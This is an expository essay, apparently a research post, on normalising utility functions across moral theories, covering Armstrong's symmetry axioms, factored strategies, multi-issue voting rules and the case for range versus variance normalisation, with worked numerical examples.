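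Factoring follows from this framework. One of Armstrong's examples has two possible actions after one observation and three after another, which makes six strategies but only five histories. Utilities for five histories cannot generate every assignment of values to six strategies. There are only four degrees of freedom, because raising the utility of every history with the first observation can cancel out lowering the utility of every history with the second. The functions on strategies that can be generated this way are exactly the factored ones.

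Armstrong then defines a stable permutation as one that preserves the set of functions that come from histories, and restricts the simple theory's symmetry axiom to stable permutations. The revised axiom is weaker than full symmetry, as the commenter had asked. For an agent that makes one observation and then acts once, with the same number of actions in each case, the stable permutations are the structure-preserving ones counted above.

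Any agent with a choice has a nontrivial stable permutation, because it can swap two actions at a decision that no other decision follows. But Armstrong shows that some strategies may stay in place under every stable permutation. Suppose an agent can either stop, or continue and receive one of two observations, with two possible actions after each. It then has five strategies, and a utility function can give 1 to stopping and 0 to the other four. If a permutation swapped stopping with another strategy, only that strategy would have the value 1, and the function would no longer factor. Only 8 of the 120 permutations of the five strategies are stable, and all 8 leave stopping in place.

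Full symmetry excludes the rule that scales each theory by the most it could gain over inaction. If inaction means stopping in this example, stable symmetry permits the rule, because the tree already distinguishes stopping from the other options.

### Two functions with the values 0 to 15

Full symmetry and its weaker form can differ even when every utility function factors. Suppose an agent has four actions available if it rains, A to D, and four if it doesn't, E to H. Two theories, u and v, assign these actions values as follows.

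| Observation | Action | Contribution to u | Contribution to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | A | 3 | 0 |
| Rain | B | 2 | 1 |
| Rain | C | 1 | 4 |
| Rain | D | 0 | 5 |
| No rain | E | 12 | 0 |
| No rain | F | 8 | 2 |
| No rain | G | 4 | 8 |
| No rain | H | 0 | 10 |

There are sixteen plans, and each plan's value is the sum of one contribution from each half of the table. Under each of u and v, these values are the whole numbers from 0 to 15, each occurring once. Full symmetry therefore requires an individual normalisation to scale u and v alike. All five methods in the examples post of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* do so, since both functions have a range of 15 and a variance of 21.25.

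No structure-preserving permutation turns u into v, because their lists of contributions differ. The lists are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 4, 8, 12 for u, and 0, 1, 4, 5 and 0, 2, 8, 10 for v. A rule that respects only the structure-preserving symmetries may therefore give u and v different scales. For example, it could divide each function by the sum of the standard deviations of its lists. This rule respects those symmetries because renaming actions within an observation doesn't change that observation's standard deviation, and exchanging observations doesn't change the sum. The sum is 1.12 + 4.47, or about 5.59, for u and 2.06 + 4.12, or about 6.18, for v.

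This difference can change the decision. Suppose the agent has 48% credence in u and 52% in v. On equal scales, the best plan is D in the rain and G otherwise, which is worth 4 under u and 13 under v, for a weighted total of 8.68. The plan of C and E is worth 13 under u and 4 under v, for a weighted total of 8.32. With summed deviations, the plan of C and E scores higher, at 1.453 against 1.437.

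The summed-deviation rule has the same form as range normalisation, so it is less contrived than it may look. The range of a factored function is the sum of the ranges of its contributions, which is 3 + 12 for u and 5 + 10 for v. Under variance normalisation with equal weight on every plan, the variances of the contributions add up instead, so the overall standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. The summed-deviation rule therefore gives less influence than variance normalisation to a theory whose concerns are spread evenly over many observations. If a theory has a deviation of 1 in each of 100 observations, variance normalisation divides its function by 10, while the summed-deviation rule divides it by 100.

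A published method also treats u and v differently. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers people who face the same decision process but have different reward functions, each known only up to scale. It represents a policy, which may randomise, by how often the policy takes each action in each state. To find a policy's value to a person, multiply each of these frequencies by that person's reward for the state and action, then add the results. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces.

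In principle, one could rank all the deterministic policies and use the Borda count, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Alamdari and colleagues instead define a policy's Borda score from each person as the share of the polytope's volume that the person ranks below it. Under both u and v, only one of the sixteen plans beats the plan worth 14. But a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope beats it with probability 1 in 46,080 under u and 1 in 64,000 under v. The score therefore depends, though only very slightly here, on how a plan's value is divided between observations. Renaming actions or exchanging observations still doesn't change the score.

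### Does the division between observations matter?

A defender of full symmetry can say that the agent is choosing one of sixteen plans, and that each theory assigns the same sixteen values across them. A permutation that is its own inverse even exchanges u and v. It pairs C and E, worth 13 and 4, with D and G, worth 4 and 13. This is the kind of exact mirror symmetry that Armstrong took as the easy case.

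This permutation turns some other factored functions into unfactored ones, but it turns u into v and v into u, and both of them factor. Even if the symmetry axiom were restricted to cases where every function factors before and after the permutation, it would still force u and v onto the same scale. So the commenter can't rely only on the point that scrambled preferences look impossible, and has to show that the division of value between observations is relevant in itself.

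There is some reason to think the division between observations is relevant. The theories differ in how much depends on the weather, since u has four fifths of its range in the dry case and v has two thirds. This difference also weakens the argument that treats u and v as a single function with uncertainty about which plan corresponds to which copy. Under the permutation, A and E correspond to the copy of D and H, while C and E correspond to the copy of D and G. Changing only the response to rain therefore changes only the response to dry weather in the copy. Ordinary uncertainty about consequences doesn't work like this, because what the agent would do in the rain has no effect on a dry day. Treating u and v as a single function still works if the copies are only positions on a scale of value, but this assumes that the division between observations is irrelevant.

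A rule can scale u and v differently without treating mere labels as substantive, though this doesn't show that equal scaling is wrong for them. The weaker axiom permits more rules because a function's scale can depend on the separate lists of contributions as well as the overall list of values, and there is more than one way to combine the separate lists. Dividing by the largest standard deviation, for example, also respects the structure. That divisor is 4.47 for u and 4.12 for v, so it gives v more influence, whereas dividing by the summed deviations gives u more.

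Other axioms can help narrow the choice of rule. With only one observation, both of these rules reduce to variance normalisation, which independence of redundant alternatives excludes. If range normalisation can still be derived from that axiom when every utility function has to factor, the result is again to scale u and v alike.

### Conditional utility and the missing probability

Utility conditional on an observation makes sense only if the utility function factors. In the last column of the weather table, the beach can't be ranked against the park given that it isn't raining, because the ranking depends on the plan for rain. For a factored function, the difference in utility between (s, t) and (s′, t) is q·(u_X(s) − u_X(s′)), whatever t is. Armstrong proves a general version for sequences of observations and actions, in which changing the rest of the plan adds only a constant. Utility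 functions that differ by a constant belong to the same class, so each class over whole strategies determines a class for the decisions that follow a given observation.

It doesn't determine q, because probability and stakes are as hard to separate here as they are for acts. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that with two states, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 can fit the same preferences. In the weather example, the museum's contribution of 2 could come from a 50% chance of rain and a utility gap of 4, or from a 10% chance and a gap of 20. The beach's contribution of 1 would then come from a gap of 2 in the first case or about 1.1 in the second.

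Savage assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) notes that this assumption often fails in insurance, legal judgments and medical decisions. Even if some probability would make the utilities the same in every state, the person might actually hold a different one. The solutions that *Identification of misreported beliefs* mentions all require data beyond choices over acts.

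The summed-deviation rule avoids this problem because it uses contributions, which already combine probability and utility. A rule that measured the stakes in u_X, without multiplying by q, would need q as an extra input. Such a rule could distinguish a theory that involves a rare disaster from one that involves a common nuisance with the same contribution, but Armstrong's f(S, p) can't, because the two theories assign the same values to strategies. An agent weighing moral theories could supply its own probability for X, but people who disagree about that probability would have no single value to supply.

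### When the parts of a plan don't add up

Being able to observe X before acting makes the strategy set a product, but it doesn't guarantee that utilities factor, because a response to one observation can affect what happens after another. In Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging*, a perfectly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100.

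The commenter's formula fails here because the payoff on heads depends on the response to tails. Since the agent has only one decision to make, one can still write the total as a sum by assigning the whole $4,950 to paying on tails. But this term is no longer the value of paying given tails, which is −$100. A conditional utility derived from the value of whole strategies would favor paying, while one derived from what happens after tails would favor refusing.

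With a small change to the example, a plan's value can no longer even be written as a sum of one term per answer. Suppose the agent must answer yes or no whichever way the coin lands, and the predictor pays $10 if the agent's answers to heads and tails would differ. The plans yes–no and no–yes are worth $10 each, and yes–yes and no–no are worth nothing. In a factored function the two pairs would have equal totals, but here they total $20 and $0. Armstrong's derivation of factoring excludes such cases because its histories depend on actions the agent takes, not actions it would have taken.

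The same pattern can also arise without a predictor, when an agent cares about the plan as a whole. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, discuss a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who have equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney to either patient outright. If the result of the toss is the observation and the choice of patient is the action, they prefer the two plans that give each patient a chance to the two that always favor the same patient. The first pair again has a higher total utility than the second, so the utility function can't factor.

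Their other example is the Allais paradox, in which someone draws one of a hundred tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

People tend to prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. Within each pair, the last column is the same, so the lotteries differ only on the first 34 tickets, and they differ in the same way in both pairs. Yet people switch from preferring the safe option on those tickets to preferring the risky one when the prize on the other tickets changes. The scrambled weather preferences, which seemed absurd for the beach and the park, have exactly this form. Many people nevertheless have similar preferences about money, perhaps because winning nothing is more painful for someone who could have had £2,400 for certain.

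Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish two assumptions behind expected utility. Separability allows the value of a prospect to be a sum of terms, one for each event. Ethical actualism holds that only what actually happens matters. An agent could count what would have happened as a separate term in the sum, and so satisfy separability but not actualism. Paul Samuelson defended separability by arguing that heads and tails can't both come up, so the choice for one should not contaminate the choice for the other. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this supports actualism, which doesn't imply separability by itself. They consider both assumptions too strict to be requirements of rationality.

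Factoring would still fail if the description of the outcome included fairness or regret, so that "Bob gets the kidney after a fair draw" differed from "Bob gets the kidney without a fair draw." Whether the draw was fair depends on what the plan would have done had the coin landed the other way, so the value of a response to heads would still vary with the response to tails. Armstrong's histories leave out what the plan would have done, because they record only observations and actions that occur.

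If we admit such preferences by allowing every function on strategies as a utility function, then every permutation preserves the set of possible functions. Every permutation is therefore stable, and Armstrong's revised axiom becomes full symmetry again. But fewer symmetries are appropriate in the kidney case. Swapping Ann and Bob only when the coin lands heads preserves the product structure but turns a fair plan into one that always favors the same patient. Of the 24 permutations of the four plans, 8 preserve the product structure, and only 4 of those also keep fair plans fair.

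## Voting rules that keep only some symmetries

When voting theorists studied votes on several issues at once, such as a referendum on three building projects or an election for several posts, they also had to decide which permutations of the alternatives a rule must respect. An alternative in such a vote combines one choice for each issue, just as a strategy combines one action for each observation. Voters rank these combinations instead of assigning them utilities.

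### One vote for each issue

Ranking all the combinations is rarely practical, since ten yes-or-no proposals have 1,024 possible combinations. Seat-by-seat voting avoids this by holding a separate vote on each issue and combining the winners. It suits voters with separable preferences, meaning that what they prefer on each issue doesn't depend on how the other issues turn out. A factored utility function without ties always gives a separable ranking.

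Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, show that the combined rule can be neutral only if the rule for each issue is neutral. Most permutations of the combinations turn separable rankings into ones that an issue-by-issue rule can't accept, so Lang and Xia test neutrality only where the permuted rankings are still acceptable. The combined rule can fail even this limited test when the rule for each issue is neutral.

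Suppose a town votes on a pool, a tennis court and a library. Alice values them at 5, 4 and −6, so she supports the first two. Bob values the court at 5, the library at 4 and the pool at −6. Carol values the library at 5, the pool at 4 and the court at −6. Each project has two supporters, so majority voting builds all three. Now suppose every −6 becomes −10. The table gives Alice's values.

| Outcome | Library at −6 | Library at −10 |
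|---|---|---|
| Pool and court | 9 | 9 |
| Pool | 5 | 5 |
| Court | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 3 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pool and library | −1 | −5 |
| Court and library | −2 | −6 |
| Library | −6 | −10 |

The only change in her ranking is that "all three" and "nothing" trade places. The same happens in Bob's and Carol's rankings, so neutrality requires the result to change from all three to nothing. But every project still has the same two supporters, so majority voting builds all three again. The result is now also inefficient, because everyone would prefer to build nothing.

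Majority voting on each issue can produce an outcome that most voters oppose, even when every issue matters equally. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three proposals. Two voters favour all three proposals, and each of the others favours a different one. Every proposal passes by three votes to two. Yet three of the five voters disagree with two of the three results, and in a direct vote between passing all the proposals and rejecting them all, these three would choose to reject them.

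### When only dictatorships are neutral

Jean-Pierre Benoît and Lewis Kornhauser proved two theorems in 2006 about issue-by-issue rules that always select a single winner. Both assume that voters have separable rankings without ties. The first is that the only efficient rules are dictatorships, unless the vote consists of exactly two yes-or-no issues. The second is that the only neutral rules are dictatorships if there are at least three issues and the rule for each issue is efficient.

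That left open the neutrality of votes on two issues where at least one issue has three or more options. It also left open rules that can return several tied winners, known as correspondences. Xia and Lang (2009) settled both cases in *A Dichotomy Theorem on the Existence of Efficient or Neutral Sequential Voting Correspondences*. Unless there are exactly two yes-or-no issues, a seat-by-seat correspondence that is neutral or efficient must be one of the following:

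- a dictatorship;
- an anti-dictatorship, which always selects one voter's last choice and can't be efficient;
- the trivial correspondence, which always returns every combination.

The trivial correspondence counts as efficient because Xia and Lang's definition requires only that any alternative every voter prefers to a winner also wins. With exactly two yes-or-no issues, majority voting on each issue is both neutral and efficient if it may return ties. In the same setting, an anonymous rule that must select a single winner can be neutral or efficient only when the number of voters is odd.

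The proof relies on swaps like the one in the town's vote. Such a swap of two combinations is possible whenever each voter prefers the first on some issue and the second on another. The voters can then rank the two next to each other in either order without changing their preferences on any single issue.

The case of two yes-or-no issues is an exception because so few permutations apply. In a separable ranking of the four combinations, the first and last choices differ on both issues, and so do the two in the middle. A permutation that turns even one separable ranking into another must therefore keep opposite combinations opposite. Only eight of the 24 permutations do so. These are exactly the structure-preserving ones, and majority voting respects all of them.

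In the town's vote, by contrast, the permutation that exchanges "all three" with "nothing" and leaves everything else in place does more than rename projects or exchange yes with no. Majority voting on each project respects every permutation that only renames projects or exchanges yes with no, so it satisfies structure-preserving symmetry. It fails the stronger condition in the dichotomy theorem, which covers any permutation that happens to keep these particular voters' rankings separable.

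### Voting in sequence

Separability is a demanding assumption because it rules out preferences such as wanting a tennis court only if the town doesn't build a pool. Sequential voting allows some of these preferences by deciding the issues in a fixed order and announcing each result before the next vote. A voter's preference on an issue may then depend on earlier issues but not on later ones. The dichotomy theorem also covers sequential rules, because the rankings they allow include all separable ones.

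In *Strongly decomposable voting rules on multiattribute domains*, Xia, Lang and Ying (2007) identify the permutations that suit sequential voting and call them decomposable. A decomposable permutation renames the options on the first issue, then those on the second in a way that may depend on the first choice, and so on. With two options on the first issue and three on the second, 2! × (3!)² = 72 of the 720 permutations are decomposable, and only 12 preserve the product structure.

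In the scrambled weather plans, for example, swapping the beach and the park only in plans that include the cinema is a decomposable permutation if rain comes first in the order. The commenter on Armstrong's post would reject this permutation, but sequential voting need not exclude it, because it allows a later preference to depend on an earlier choice.

If the rule for each issue is neutral and may return ties, the sequential rule respects every decomposable permutation that leaves all the rankings acceptable. It may not respect other permutations, but Xia and colleagues prove that it is "nearly neutral", meaning that it is neutral on a set of profiles whose share of all acceptable profiles approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If the order of the issues isn't fixed in advance, the theorem also requires issues with the same number of options to use the same rule, because exchanging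 those issues then becomes a relevant permutation.

The proof uses profiles that contain every possible pattern of preferences on the issues. Any permutation that isn't decomposable turns at least one of these patterns into a ranking that isn't a valid input to the rule, so the neutrality test doesn't apply. With enough voters, almost every profile contains all the patterns.

The number of voters needed can be very large. A profile needs at least one voter for each pattern, and while two yes-or-no issues have only eight patterns, two issues with four options each have 24⁵, or about eight million. An agent weighing a handful of moral theories falls far short of that, so near neutrality gives it little reassurance.

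### Few rankings are separable

Lang and Xia compare separable preferences with preferences that fit a sequential vote, in the case of one yes-or-no issue and one issue with k options. They show that at most 2(k!)² of the (2k)! possible rankings are separable. The exact share is 2/(k + 1)!. The share that fits a sequential vote starting with the yes-or-no issue is 2/2ᵏ.

| Options on the other issue | Separable | Fits the sequential vote |
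|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 16 |
| 10 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 512 |

*The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (Beveridge and Calaway, 2020) cites a result by Hodge and TerHaar about votes on many yes-or-no issues. As the number of issues grows, a random ranking becomes almost certain to have no separable part, meaning that preferences about any group of issues depend on the remaining issues.

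Real preferences aren't random, but many aren't separable either. If a voter's ranking of committees is separable, the first-choice committee has their favourite candidate for every seat and the last-choice committee has their least favourite, so the two share no members. But in a 2003 university election that Ratliff studied, more than half the voters had first and last choices that shared a member.

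Barcelo, Bernstein, Bockting-Conrad and colleagues (2018) cite this election in *Algebraic Voting Theory & Representations of Sₘ ≀ Sₙ*, which analyses committees with one member from each of n departments. Each department has m candidates, and voters rank whole committees. The wreath product Sₘ ≀ Sₙ is the group of structure-preserving permutations, which rearrange the departments and rename the candidates within each. They define neutrality using only these permutations, because arbitrary exchanges of committees don't correspond to any renaming of the people on them.

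With two departments and two candidates in each, there are four committees and 24 rankings, which fall into three classes of eight. A ranking's class depends on whether the committee that shares no member with the voter's first choice comes second, third or last. The separable rankings are those where it comes last. No renaming moves a ranking from one class to another, so a rule could count separable ballots twice and still respect every renaming, although it would violate full neutrality. With four candidates in each of the two departments, there are about 18 billion classes.

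Requiring a voting rule to respect only the renamings leaves much undecided. Barcelo and colleagues prove that even rules that award points by position, as the Borda count does, can produce arbitrarily different results from the same ballots if their point scales differ enough.

### Choosing which permutations to respect

In *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, Bubboloni and Gori (2019) treat the choice of symmetries as part of designing a rule. The designer chooses a group V of permutations of the people and a group W of permutations of the alternatives. A group of permutations contains the inverse of each member and the result of applying any two in succession. Rearranging the people by a permutation in V must not change the outcome, and relabeling the alternatives by a permutation in W must relabel the outcome in the same way. If a committee has a chair with special powers, for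 example, V might contain only permutations that leave the chair in place.

Their main question is when a rule can avoid ties. A rule that respects V and W may still return several tied rankings, as the Borda count does. All the ties can be broken while still respecting V and W if and only if |W| and γ(V) have no common factor greater than 1. Here |W| is the number of permutations in W. Each permutation in V moves people around in cycles, and γ(V) is the least common multiple, over all permutations in V, of the greatest common divisor of each permutation's cycle lengths.

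Suppose three friends with equal standing rank the four weather plans, A, B, C and D. Leaving everyone in place gives three cycles of length 1, and the greatest common divisor of the lengths is 1. Swapping two friends gives cycles of lengths 2 and 1, with divisor 1. Rotating all three gives one cycle of length 3, with divisor 3. So γ(V) is 3.

If W contains all 24 permutations of the plans, both numbers are divisible by 3, so some ties are unavoidable. For example, say the friends' rankings are ABCD, BCAD and CABD. Replacing A with B, B with C and C with A turns each friend's ranking into another friend's, so by anonymity the result must stay the same. But by neutrality, A, B and C must also change places in the result, so it cannot be a single ranking without ties.

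With three friends, a rule without ties exists if W contains only the eight structure-preserving permutations, because 3 and 8 have no common factor greater than 1. None of the eight moves three plans in a cycle. With four friends, ties are unavoidable whether W contains only these eight permutations or all permutations of the plans.

The theorem allows voters to submit any ranking. All three rankings in the example put D last, and a separable ranking with D last must put D's opposite first, so at most one of the three is separable. The obstacle would disappear if the friends had separable preferences. The condition also becomes sufficient but not necessary when the rule selects one winner or a fixed number of winners instead of a full ranking.

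### Candidates who are also voters

In the previous example, people and alternatives could be permuted independently. This makes little sense when a club elects a president from among its members, because exchanging Alice and Bob only as voters would turn Alice's vote for herself into Bob's vote for Alice. The natural symmetry exchanges them as both voters and candidates. It will matter again for people whose preferences are mainly about themselves.

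Bubboloni and Nardi (2023), in *Symmetry groups for social preference functions*, define a rule's symmetry group as the set of all pairs, one permutation of the people and one of the alternatives, that the rule respects when both are applied together. They use an example with three voters and two alternatives to prove that this group need not split into a group for people and a group for alternatives. The group of the following rule does not split. Alice, Bob and Carol vote, and the candidates are Alice and Bob.

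- If Alice and Bob vote for the same candidate, that candidate wins.
- If both vote for themselves, Carol's choice wins.
- If each votes for the other, the candidate Carol didn't choose wins.

Exchanging Alice and Bob as both voters and candidates always exchanges the winner, as it should. But suppose both vote for themselves and Carol votes for Alice, so Alice wins. If Alice and Bob exchange ballots, each votes for the other and Bob wins, so the rule isn't anonymous. If we instead swap the candidates' names on all three original ballots, Alice and Bob again vote for each other, but Carol votes for Bob. Alice still wins, so the rule isn't neutral either.

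Joint symmetry can also be easier to satisfy than full anonymity and full neutrality together. Bubboloni and Gori show that, when n of the h voters are the candidates, a ranking rule without ties can respect all the joint permutations exactly when h and n have no common factor greater than 1. Four voters can therefore use such a rule to rank three candidates from among themselves. The rule couldn't be both fully anonymous and fully neutral, because γ(V) would be 4 and |W| would be 6, which share the factor 2. If every voter is a candidate, h equals n and no rule without ties respects all the joint permutations.

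### From rankings to utilities

These results partly support the commenter's position. A designer who rejects full symmetry can still choose a smaller symmetry group and work out what it implies, but the choice needs a reason. The symmetries used in committee elections preserve the division into seats because candidates stand for particular seats, while those used in sequential voting preserve only the order of the issues. For strategies, the corresponding reason is that each response applies to a particular observation.

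The dichotomy theorem doesn't transfer to utilities as easily, because it depends on swaps that change a ranking without changing any preference on a single issue. Utilities contain more information than rankings, so such a swap can stop a utility function from factoring. In the first version of the town's vote, Alice's values for "all three" and "library" add up to −3, as do her values for the other two outcomes that include the library. Swapping only her values for "all three" and "nothing" would change the first total to −6, and her utility function would no longer factor. Some permutations outside the structure-preserving group still work for utilities, such as the one that exchanges the two functions with values from 0 to 15, but far fewer than for rankings.

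The coprimality condition also matters less for Armstrong's rules because they allow indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two plans can pick either without ranking it above the other.

Adding range-normalised utilities solves the town's problem. All three voters have the same range, so their values can be added without rescaling. When the unwanted project is worth −6, each project has a total of 5 + 4 − 6 = 3, and the town builds all three. When it is worth −10, each total is −1, and the town builds nothing, as neutrality required. This rule falls outside the dichotomy theorem, which covers only rules that decide each issue from people's rankings of its options. Under range normalisation, Alice's influence on the decision about the pool also depends on how much she has at stake in the court and the library.

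## Duplicate strategies and irrelevant observations

When a theory's scale depends on the whole strategy set, distant parts of that set can affect the decision at hand. Menu independence would prevent this, but it conflicts with symmetry. Some changes to a strategy set seem too trivial to matter, such as discovering that one can sign a contract in blue ink as well as black. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, Armstrong settles for axioms about changes like this, that make no difference to any theory.

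### Changes that no theory cares about

Under cloning indifference, deleting one of two duplicate strategies does not change the value of f. If every theory with positive weight gives strategies s₁ and s₂ the same utility, then f(S, p) = f(S − {s₁}, p).

Two more axioms concern observations. Suppose the agent is about to observe either o or o′. The difference between them is irrelevant if the strategies available after o can be matched one to one with those available after o′, and matched strategies have equal value under every theory with positive weight. Weak irrelevance requires that the aggregate stay the same if o becomes impossible and o′ always takes its place. Strong irrelevance requires the same when the agent might also observe something else, o″.

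*Intertheoretic utility comparison* restates the strong axiom in terms of worlds. An agent is in world W₀, W₁ or W₂ and learns which before it acts. If no theory distinguishes W₁ from W₂, the axiom requires each theory to have the same scale as it would if W₂'s probability were added to W₁'s.

When utilities factor, all these conditions follow from isomorphism invariance and the version of independence of redundant alternatives for changing menus. A clone is redundant because everyone considers it exactly as good as the strategy it duplicates. An irrelevant observation lets the agent respond to o as in plan s and to o′ as in plan t. If o has probability r, given that one of the two occurs, this mixed plan has the same value under every theory as a lottery that gives s with probability r and t with probability 1 − r. The mixed plans are therefore redundant, and deleting them leaves a copy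 of the original strategy set. Armstrong also considered an axiom of this sort, under which, if three strategies are worth 1, 0 and −1 under every theory, the middle one can be dropped.

### How the five normalisations fare

Armstrong checked the five normalisations against these axioms and one more, utility reflection, which requires that a theory and its exact opposite have the same scale.

| Normalisation | Cloning indifference | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance | Utility reflection |
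|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Max-mean | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Mean-min | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Variance | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Mean difference | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Max-mean and mean-min fail utility reflection because reversing a theory's preferences turns the gap above its mean into the gap below it.

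Every failure of cloning indifference occurs because a duplicate changes the average. In an example based on one in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, two theories have equal weight. The first values strategies 1, 2 and 3 at −1, 1 and 0, and the second values them at −1, 0 and 1. Both theories assign the same three values, so all five methods give them equal scales, and strategies 2 and 3 tie. Adding a clone of strategy 3 has the following effect.

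| Normalisation | Divide u by | Divide v by | Total for 2 | Total for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Max-mean | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Mean-min | 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean difference | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Variance | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.41 | 1.21 |

The clone makes strategy 3 win under max-mean and lose under the three methods below it. Only range normalisation preserves the tie.

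Mean difference normalisation also fails weak irrelevance. Suppose an agent has three actions, with values 1, 0 and 0 under u and 1, ½ and 0 under v. The mean difference is 4/9 for both. If the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss before acting, it has nine plans, and the mean differences become 28/81 for u and 26/81 for v. The toss makes no difference to value under either theory, but v now has about 8% more weight than u.

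Several of the passes in the table assume that the observation comes before any choice. Suppose an agent can stop, or continue and then turn left or right. Theory u gives 1 to stopping and 0 to the rest, and v gives 1 to turning left and 0 to the rest. Both have a mean of 1/3, so max-mean gives them equal weight. Now suppose that an agent that continues will see a red or a blue car, with equal probability, before it turns. There are now five strategies instead of three, and the mean falls to 1/5 under u and rises to 2/5 under v, so max-mean gives v a third more weight than u. Mean-min and variance normalisation also change the relative weights, but range normalisation doesn't. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* raises the same difficulty: an option that leads to twenty later choices could count as one strategy or as twenty.

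### Splitting a world in two

Variance normalisation's failure of the strong axiom is the most instructive. Let qᵢ be the probability of observation i, and let uᵢ be the theory's utility function for the responses to it. For a factored utility function u,

range(u) = Σ qᵢ·range(uᵢ)

variance(u) = Σ qᵢ²·variance(uᵢ).

Ranges add because the best plan contains the best response to every observation and the worst plan contains the worst response to every observation. Variances add because the responses in a uniformly random plan are independent. Multiplying a function by q multiplies its variance by q².

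Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in world 1 or world 2 and finds out which before it acts. Each world offers two actions. Under theory u, only the action in world 1 matters, and the two actions there are worth 1 and 0. Theory v values the actions in world 2 the same way and ignores world 1. The values 0 and 1, weighted equally, have a variance of ¼, and each world has probability ½, so the variance of each theory over the four plans is (½)² × ¼ = 1/16.

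If the agent in world 1 will also see an irrelevant detail, a car that is red or blue with equal probability, the variance of u becomes (¼)² × ¼ + (¼)² × ¼ = 1/32, while the variance of v stays at 1/16. Variance normalisation therefore multiplies u's weight by √2, or about 1.41. The variance of u falls because a random plan often takes the good action after one colour and the bad action after the other. The range of u is still ½.

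The extra weight makes no difference yet, because u and v never conflict. Suppose there is also a world 3, with probability 1%, in which u assigns the two actions values of 1 and 0, and v assigns them 0 and 1. Worlds 1 and 2 each have probability 49.5%, and the agent has 45% credence in u and 55% in v. Without the cars, the two theories have equal scales, so the agent follows v in world 3. With the cars, u's weight rises to about 0.64, compared with 0.55 for v, so the agent follows u. The colour of cars in world 1 therefore changes what the agent does in world 3, where it sees no cars.

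This fault does not violate weak irrelevance, which applies only when the duplicate observations are the only ones. If they have probabilities r and 1 − r, the split multiplies every theory's variance by r² + (1 − r)², so the relative weights stay the same. If there is a third observation, the split does not reduce the variance it contributes, so theories for which the choice after that observation matters lose influence.

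Armstrong considers this a big worry, since the agent might see whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder than expected, or what colour of ink someone used in a proposal. Some such details are harmless. If the star has the same chance of looking red in every world, observing its colour splits every world in the same proportions, and every variance shrinks by the same factor. The problem arises when some worlds contain more irrelevant detail than others, which must be common, because an agent outdoors sees more cars than one that stays at home.

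### Equal say

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Will MacAskill and Toby Ord nevertheless defend variance normalisation in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). They appeal to a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what the agent does.

In one of their arguments, they measure a theory's influence by its distance from indifference. An indifferent theory rates all options alike, so it has no effect on the decision. If there are two options, each theory is a point whose coordinates are its values for the options, and the indifferent theories form the diagonal. A theory with values −4 and 1 lies about 3.5 units from the diagonal, while one with values 3 and 4 lies about 0.7 units away. For any fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's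 values, so theories at the same distance have the same variance.

The result depends on how one measures distance. Summing the differences along each axis leads to normalising by the average distance from the median, and taking the largest difference leads to range normalisation. The paper favours ordinary Euclidean distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but doesn't present this reason as conclusive.

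Another argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know how its credence will be divided among theories, and a theory T receives a tiny bit of extra credence. The chance that this reverses the agent's choice between options A and B is proportional to the gap between their values under T. If equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, mean difference normalisation provides it. But it also matters how much better the new choice is under T, which is again the size of the gap. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, and averaging the squared gaps over all pairs of options gives twice the variance.

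Both arguments count every option equally. The proof about voting power assumes full symmetry in a probability distribution over theories, so that before the agent knows how its credence will be divided, shuffling the options' labels wouldn't change what it expects. Plans don't satisfy this assumption if every theory factors. We can infer nothing about an option from the values of three arbitrary others, but the values of museum and beach, museum and park, and cinema and beach determine the value of cinema and park.

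One can also doubt the principle itself, because it's possible to be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake, perhaps the agent should represent it that way. The paper acknowledges this objection and replies that equal say is still useful when no fact settles how theories compare, or when the true comparison would let a fanatical theory dominate. The three philosophers disagree about whether the principle bears on how theories really compare.

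### The objection to range normalisation

The paper's main objection to range normalisation is also fanaticism. In its example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, one lie on the absolutist theory counts for as much as the entire utilitarian range, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

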